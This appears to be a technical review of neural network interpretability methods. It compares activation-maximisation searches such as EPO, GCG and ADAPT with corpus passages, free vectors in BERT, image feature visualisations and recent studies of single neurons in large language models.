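EPO's lead over the corpus scan on random directions in Pythia's residual stream disappeared once its prompts had to be fluent. When Thompson and colleagues kept only the EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, the corpus passages scored slightly higher, though the two distributions were broadly similar.

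The comparison is a little unfair to EPO, because the corpus passages did not have to meet the limit. A few percent of ordinary passages would probably not meet it, and passages with extreme alignment may be more unusual than most.

The corpus scan also took less computation than EPO for the 350 directions in the test. The scan processed 100 million tokens. One EPO run processes about 0.9 million, so if each direction had one run, EPO processed more than 300 million in total, and it also needs backward passes. For a single direction, though, the scan would have processed over 100 times as many tokens as EPO.

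The alignment of EPO's best prompts was about 7.5 standard deviations above the average for random text. Among prompts within three standard deviations of the best, the most fluent had cross-entropies very similar to those of the Pile. Giving up about 40% of that alignment was therefore enough to reach the fluency of ordinary text.

EPO found fluent prompts that activated the "example" neuron more strongly than the corpus did. At a cross-entropy of 4, their activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the top passages from 500 million tokens. The number of runs may explain the different result. Thompson and colleagues pooled 60 runs for this neuron, and the best activation with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 in one run to 8.6 in another. With so much variation, a single run per direction would often miss the best fluent prompt.

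### Optimised text for SAE latents

*ContextBench* (2025, revised 2026) tested fluent search on 205 SAE latents, chosen by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these latents respond to a single word, and others to a topic or a style of writing. The study counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often mean that a text repeats one word.

The table shows how often each method found a higher activation than the best corpus passage, and how often it found a higher activation than a text GPT-4o wrote after seeing the corpus passages and an automatic description of the latent. The last column gives the average activation ratio.

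| Method | Higher than corpus | Higher than GPT-4o | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% | 3.1 |
| EPO with rewriting by GPT-4o | 94.9% | 98.7% | 3.6 |
| EPO with gap-filling by LLaDA | 96.9% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 2.1 |

These percentages seem to come from the 102 Gemma latents alone. The appendix says that its detailed results cover only those latents, and it repeats the win rates with one small difference.

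In a direct comparison, the version with GPT-4o beat plain EPO on 57% of latents and lost on 38%. With about 100 latents, the 95% interval around each figure extends nearly ten percentage points either way. The advantage over the corpus is far too large for chance to explain, but the ranking of the three EPO versions is less certain.

A cross-entropy limit of 9 is also a lenient test of fluency. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the prompt with "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware" would pass, although cross-entropies from different models and text lengths are only roughly comparable. Cross-entropy does seem to be a sound measure of fluency. Five people rated 80 sentences from the story task, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the cross-entropy.

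The most useful results are two cases in which optimised text corrected a misleading impression of a latent. The top corpus passages for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities. EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past, so that label was too narrow. Another latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions of SAE latents. The optimised texts showed that it responds mostly to the number "1". The texts GPT-4o wrote from the description did not activate it strongly.

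These are selected examples, and *ContextBench* doesn't report how often optimised text improves a label. But they do show a way to check a label. If text written from a latent's label activates the latent weakly, and optimised text with a different theme activates it strongly, the label is probably wrong or incomplete.

The more varied the related words a latent responds to, the more the EPO versions gained over the corpus passages and over GPT-4o. This fits the idea that a search can find combinations of cues that a corpus doesn't contain.

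### Why EPO wins one benchmark and loses the other

*ContextBench* ranks EPO above GCG, while the benchmark by Cardoso and colleagues ranks them in the opposite order. Both used SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, but they gave the two methods different tasks and different numbers of attempts.

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency filter | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | None |
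| Activation that counts | Highest at any token | Last token |
| GCG | 3 searches with 1 prompt each | 6 searches with 1 prompt each |
| EPO | 3 searches with 8 prompts each | 1 search with 6 prompts |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |

The filter explains part of the conflict. In *ContextBench*, only 124 of GCG's 306 outputs fell within the permitted range, and GCG had no valid output for about a fifth of the latents.

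The filter can't be the whole explanation, because EPO's average ratio was also higher without it. The number of attempts probably explains the rest. In *ContextBench*, both methods began from three texts, but EPO developed eight prompts from each and GCG only one. In the other benchmark, GCG had the advantage of more independent searches.

Another result in *ContextBench* supports this. When the experimenters maximised the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the fluency range. GCG had also produced more outputs, 2,391 in total, or about 23 per latent instead of three. The new score may have helped too, since each repeat of a strong token raises the average, and the repetition quickly becomes predictable to the model. The experiment changed the score and the number of outputs together, so it cannot separate their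 effects.

A fluency filter can reverse a ranking by itself. A smaller test in *ContextBench* replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as EPO's assistant in the story task. The average effect on the model's next word fell from 2.18 to 1.71, but the texts became much more fluent. Among texts within the permitted fluency range, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

The two benchmarks are compatible. EPO is better when the text must be reasonably fluent, while several independent GCG searches are better when only activation matters and the budget is small. Running both methods with the same starting texts and number of candidates, then scoring the results with and without the filter, would show how much of the difference comes from the algorithms.

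### Stronger penalties and lower activations

Cardoso and colleagues found that a fluency penalty did not help GCG reach higher activations. They added the penalty on 50 latents, most of them difficult, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and higher values led to lower activations across the whole set. The penalty may have kept the search away from regions of gibberish where it tends to get stuck, but any such benefit was smaller than the loss from ruling out prompts.

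The penalty didn't make the prompts easier to interpret either. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus passages). Prompts from GCG with $\lambda = 1$ received about the same ratings as prompts from GCG without a penalty.

This is weaker evidence against fluency than it may seem, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. A penalty of 0.58 for an unlikely word is substantial for a Pythia neuron that reaches 5, but hardly matters for an SAE latent that reaches 100. Cardoso and colleagues note that latents in later layers typically have much higher activations, and most of the latents in the ratings came from the last three layers. A weight of 1 may therefore have been too small to make many prompts more readable. The researchers did not collect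 ratings for the higher weights.

The weight of ADAPT's own penalty grows during the search. In round $t$ it is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

which reaches half its maximum in round $t_{\text{mid}}$ and then levels off. The number $s$ sets how suddenly it rises, and $\lambda_{\max}$ was 3 in the benchmark. ADAPT can also exempt prompts whose cross-entropy is already below a chosen threshold. The search can therefore find a strong pattern first and improve the wording afterwards. The test with GCG applied its penalty from the start, so, as Cardoso and colleagues point out, it does not directly show whether ADAPT's late penalty helps or hurts.

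Even a successful penalty makes text predictable, but not necessarily relevant. Saini and colleagues found that their most effective prompts were often fragments in several languages, and they chose not to equate low cross-entropy with readability. Their search for prompts that reduce flattery in Llama 3.1 produced "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", which was one of the more natural-looking results. It reads like part of a real sentence, but nothing in it suggests why it would reduce flattery.

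## Whether a stronger activation gives a truer description

Activation maximisation assumes, as Baeumel and colleagues state, that the input that activates a neuron most strongly shows what kind of information the neuron encodes. They also treat the size of the activation as a measure of faithfulness, so they take a low activation to mean a poor description. If they are right, free vectors describe BERT's neurons well and words describe them badly, even though nobody can read the vectors.

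### What the 3% figure measures

Baeumel and colleagues' main evidence is that the best word in BERT produces on average only 3% of the activation that a free vector produces. This evidence has some force, because a function is easy to misjudge from a small part of its range. For example, the toy neuron that computes the smaller of two coordinates gave 0 for both word A and word B, and only a vector between them showed that it detects two properties together.

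However, people mostly want a description so that they can predict what a neuron will do. Let $D$ be the inputs they care about, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the activation that the description predicts for input $x$. A natural measure of error is the average squared difference

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[(f(x) - \hat f(x))^2\big].$$

This formula doesn't include the highest possible activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1.3 for "sofa", 0 for every other word, and 42 for some free vector. If $D$ consists of single words, the label "sofa" predicts every activation exactly. The free vector doesn't help predict activations on words unless someone can tell which words behave like it, and in BERT the word nearest to the vector was almost never the one that activated the neuron most.

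Much of the dispute is therefore about $D$. BERT never receives these free vectors when it processes text, so a description that is wrong about them can still be right about everything BERT does with text. Some models do receive inputs that match no word, such as soft prompts, which are free vectors, and the mixtures of tokens used in "soft thinking". For those uses $D$ has to be wider, but it still wouldn't include every vector that a search might find.

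Baeumel and colleagues call their optimised vectors "maximally faithful interpretations" but later concede that the vectors may be adversarial inputs. Both can be true only if "faithful" just means "highly activating". Under that definition, words are unfaithful by the 3% figure, but the figure isn't evidence that they describe the neurons badly.

### Vectors that match no word deeper in the network

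A defender of free vectors could reply that most layers of a transformer never receive plain word embeddings. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions and usually matches no word, so it would be unfair to reject a free vector for not matching one.

This reply is partly right. Suppose attention gives the second position of the text "A B" the average of $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A later neuron whose activation is the smaller coordinate has an activation of 0.5 on this text and 0 on either word alone. A free search at a single position can also find $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same vector that the two-word text produces, and so reveal something true about the neuron that a search over single words would miss.

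For a neuron that computes $e_1 - e_2$, the best free vector of length 1 is $(0.71, -0.71)$, with an activation of 1.41. But an average of A and B never has a negative coordinate, so no text in this model can produce that vector. The highest activation from text is 1, which A alone gives.

The key question is therefore whether the internal state just before the neuron resembles one that some text produces. One could test this by running a large corpus through the model and measuring the distance from the free vector's internal state to the nearest state the corpus produces. Baeumel and colleagues compared their vectors with words only at the input, so we can't tell from their results whether the internal states are similar.

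If missing context were the main reason for the gap between words and free vectors, the gap would probably grow with depth, because later neurons depend more on context. In their data for BERT, it shrinks from about 36-fold in the first layer to 29-fold in the last. This is only mild evidence against the reply, because attention mixes positions even in the first layer.

### Human ratings of optimised prompts

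The best evidence for the assumption comes from Cardoso and colleagues, whose three raters judged prompts for 60 SAE latents. For the GCG prompts, activation correlated with interpretability at 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any corpus passage were easy to interpret, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations.

A correlation of this size accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Disagreement between raters usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. But Cardoso and colleagues added ten of the 60 latents because their activation ratios were above 1, and adding cases from one end of the range tends to strengthen a correlation.

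The correlation is also across different latents, so it can't show that raising the activation of one latent makes its prompt clearer. For example, a latent that responds to a common word may be both easy to maximise and easy to recognise. The comparison between methods is better evidence, because all the methods targeted the same latents. ADAPT usually reaches higher activations than GCG, and its prompts received significantly higher ratings. ADAPT also takes tokens from the language model's own predictions, which might make its prompts more readable at any activation. But fluency probably isn't the whole explanation, since adding a fluency penalty to GCG didn't significantly change its ratings.

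Before judging how well each prompt fitted a latent, the raters saw an explanation written by Cardoso and colleagues, along with the top corpus passages. The top score required a match with those passages, so a prompt with the same pattern in another language would get a 4 instead of a 5, even if it correctly showed that the latent responds to several languages. The ratings therefore partly measure agreement with dataset search.

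Cardoso and colleagues conclude that optimising for activation recovers meaningful patterns and doesn't just exploit artefacts. That seems a fair reading for these prompts, but it doesn't carry over to free vectors. Every prompt in the study consisted of real tokens, so every internal state was one that some text can produce. Low activations often meant that the search had failed to find the latent's pattern, so a higher activation was a better sign that the search had found it. A free vector that activates a neuron 33 times as strongly as the best word is far outside the range in which the raters saw this relationship.

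The targets also differ. SAE latents are designed to be inactive on most inputs, which favours a narrow theme, but nothing similar pushes a coordinate of BERT's feed-forward output towards one. Raters can look for a pattern in ten tokens but have no comparable way to look for one in 768 numbers. To rate a free vector, they would first have to convert it to words, and the rating would then depend on the conversion.

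### One neuron, three themes

The corpus passages used as the standard for these ratings can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the BERT model that Baeumel and colleagues later studied. The neurons in the 2021 study were coordinates of the final layer's output at the text's opening marker token, a vector that people often use to represent a whole sentence.

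For neuron 221, the top sentences from a dataset of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have seen a clear theme and had no reason to doubt it.

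Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held a neuron's top sentences or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random ones. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, but individual annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, so the exact number depends on the annotator.

Random directions in the same space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in this space, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences differ in topic from one dataset to another.

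For 38% of the pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped, so we can't always treat the theme with the highest activation as the real one and the others as weaker side effects. An optimiser would return one of these themes, or a fourth, and a small difference in activation might decide which.

A neuron's weaker activations can contain information that its strongest ones don't show. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each dataset into five bands by activation and counted how often common tokens occurred in each band. For neuron 275, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% for randomly ordered bands. In 1.9% of pairs, the trend appeared in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance if the datasets were independent.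 Some neurons may therefore track something consistent across all kinds of text, even though their top ten sentences suggest a different theme in each dataset.

These findings concern one position in one small model, and Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at earlier layers. Still, the findings give reason to doubt that the top passages from a single corpus are a good standard for judging an optimised input. If the input and the passages suggest different descriptions, the description based on the passages may be the wrong one.

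### Predicting activations from pictures

A fairer way to compare descriptions is to test whether they help someone predict what a neuron will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that strongly activate one feature map of GoogLeNet, an image network. A feature map is one detector that the network applies at every position of an image. The pictures were either photographs from a dataset or optimised images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. People then had to pick which of two new photographs also activated the feature map strongly.

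| Example images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Several optimised images | 82% |
| Several photographs | 92% |
| One optimised image | 65% |
| One photograph | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, so optimised images clearly helped. But people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer. Experts did no better than other participants. Photographs were also more helpful when Borowski and colleagues tested only feature maps they had chosen as easy to interpret.

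The task gives photographs an advantage, because the images to choose between were also photographs. If a feature map detects the heads of dogs, and most dogs in the dataset stand on grass, people can often choose correctly by looking for grass. Optimisation is supposed to remove such misleading associations, but in this test they help people answer correctly. The photographs also came from the two extremes of activation, so the result is weak evidence about images that activate the feature map at, for example, 70% of its maximum. Borowski and colleagues mention that limitation as a common criticism of maximally activating images.

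A second experiment removed part of this advantage. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. Grass in the background would no longer be a useful clue if only the head mattered. Optimised images should help people predict this if they show what causes the activation. People were right 68% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no example images. The optimised images offered no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives.

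In vision, even images made to activate a unit as strongly as possible did not explain it better than ordinary photographs. One possible reason, from Cammarata's recent work, is that GoogLeNet has architectural problems that make its later layers unusually hard to interpret. But photographs were more helpful in most layers, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

For text, a similar test would show people a few optimised prompts or corpus passages for a neuron and ask them which of two new passages activates it more. The new passages should come from a different dataset and include some that activate the neuron moderately. This would be more informative than asking whether a prompt contains a visible pattern, since an obvious pattern can still predict activation poorly.

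### Matching realistic activations instead of maximising

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, dropped maximisation from image visualisation. Their method starts from a set of reference images and looks for a new image that produces a similar distribution of activations inside the network. For each channel $c$ of a chosen layer $\ell$, it sorts the activations at all $P$ positions from highest to lowest and compares them with the sorted activations from the references:

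$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell, c} \frac{1}{P} \sum_{k=1}^{P} \big(a^{(k)}_{\ell,c}(x) - \bar a^{(k)}_{\ell,c}\big)^2 .$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest activation in the new image and $\bar a^{(k)}$ is the average of the $k$-th highest activations in the references.

Suppose a channel detects eyes, and a typical photograph gives the values 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions. An image filled with eyes might give 9, 9, 9 and 9. Maximising the average activation would favour the image filled with eyes, but the new objective gives it a penalty of 56.5. An image with the values 0, 9, 1 and 0 gets no penalty, because the eye may be anywhere.

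A second step deals with features that merely appear alongside what the neuron detects. A neuron that detects a bird's beak may often be active in images with grass, so matching all the activations would put grass in the result. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron.

They also made images for each of the network's output classes and used the same network to classify them. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, assigned the intended class to only 21.3% of the images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The figure was 29.4% for MACO, a newer maximisation method, and 99.9% for VITAL. Maximisation had raised the score for the intended class, but some other class usually scored higher. On ConvNeXt, a more modern network, the two maximisation methods did better, at 60% and 66%, but were still well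 below VITAL.

Without further training, the CLIP model chose the intended class for 66.6% of VITAL's ResNet50 images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were also easier to understand.

For neurons inside the network, however, the reference images are the parts of photographs that activate the neuron most. VITAL therefore begins with a dataset search and inherits any bias in the dataset. In part of the human study, participants judged how well each image matched the neuron's most activating photographs, which is close to what VITAL optimises. The ratings for ADAPT have a similar weakness.

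A free search in BERT could use the same idea by maximising a neuron while penalising internal activations that are unusual for text. If the 33-fold gap mostly disappeared, it would probably have come from states that text doesn't produce. If most of the gap remained, there would be a much stronger case that words miss something important. The penalty should be based on a broad corpus, since a narrow one would rule out unusual but possible text.

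### Neurons with one main job

Several studies in late 2026 reached much more optimistic conclusions about single neurons than Baeumel and colleagues had. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By comparison, Cammarata reports that a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

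A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and counting the two signs separately matters because of how these models compute a hidden unit. In Qwen and Llama models, a hidden unit multiplies two functions of its input $r$:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(w_g \cdot r)\,(w_u \cdot r).$$

The first factor is the gate. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to its input for large positive values and never falls below about −0.28. When the gate is open (large and positive), the second factor determines the sign of $h$. The unit then adds its output vector $w$ to the residual stream if $h$ is positive and subtracts it if $h$ is negative.

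A neuron can therefore have two different jobs, one for each sign, and still count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. The estimate is also preliminary, and it depends on how many weak activations one includes and how similar two jobs must be to count as one.

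The studies that seem to disagree also examined different quantities:

| Study | Model | What counts as a neuron | Activations examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baeumel and colleagues | BERT | Coordinate of the feed-forward output | Highest positive value, for one word or one free vector |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | BERT | Coordinate of the final layer's output at the opening marker | Top ten sentences in each dataset |
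| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Hidden unit | Each sign separately |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hidden unit | Both ends of the range |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama 3.1 8B, in the main example | Hidden unit | What the unit adds to the residual stream |

Most neurons could have one main job without any single neuron encoding a word. An output coordinate in BERT combines 3,072 hidden units, so it could mix thousands of jobs even if each unit had only one. A neuron's job also need not correspond to a word. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to text about the Titanic, which can be worded in many ways.

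For the same reason, the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT is weak evidence against hidden units. They found it equally for neurons and random directions, as one would expect if a coordinate of the final layer's output is just another direction. To find out whether hidden units are more consistent across datasets, someone would have to repeat the comparison on them.

### When the highest activation misses the job

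Shone and Dunlap give an example in which a neuron's effect is clearer than the inputs that activate it. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output "John", both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see password crackers and the Bible, and might conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions.

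This unit also shows how maximisation can fail. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap describe, its activation is negative whenever the gate is open, so the unit promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. A search for the highest positive activation would move away from those cases. It might find an input with an open gate and a positive second factor, a combination they did not observe, or one where both factors are negative, although the first factor is then at most 0.28 in magnitude. Either way, the search could return a strongly activating input that reveals nothing about "John".

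Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure describes outputs at a particular moment, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. It does suggest that a description should cover what a neuron adds to the model as well as what activates it. Cammarata reports that an automated tool mistakenly labelled some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated to its main function, because it used only the preceding text and the next word was often "boat".

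Tigges and colleagues provide the strongest support for studying high activations, and it doesn't depend on how high an activation could go in theory. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. But they studied activations on real text, so the results don't extend to free vectors.

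Weaker activations may matter more in smaller models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. Most of the optimisation studies used BERT and Gemma 2 2B, which are closer in size to the smaller models in this test. A description of only a neuron's strongest activations may therefore leave out more of what these two models do.

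How well a neuron's strongest activations represent its weaker ones seems to vary between neurons. Cammarata's Titanic neuron activates more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, so its theme broadens but remains recognisable. The "example" neuron in Pythia loses its theme altogether at lower activations. A single maximising input isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions of neurons by using them to predict activations. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage,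 though only where the neuron was strongly active.

When a model wrote text from descriptions of neurons, the text activated those neurons more strongly than the best corpus passages did. This supports a more modest claim, that a description probably contains something correct if someone can use it to write strongly activating text. A strongly activating input on its own is weaker evidence for a description, because a search can find one without anyone understanding why it works.

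Practical use provides another test. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. How well such results extend to unfamiliar text is an open question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in such situations, and an optimised prompt of real tokens can reveal the failure even when no corpus contains an example.
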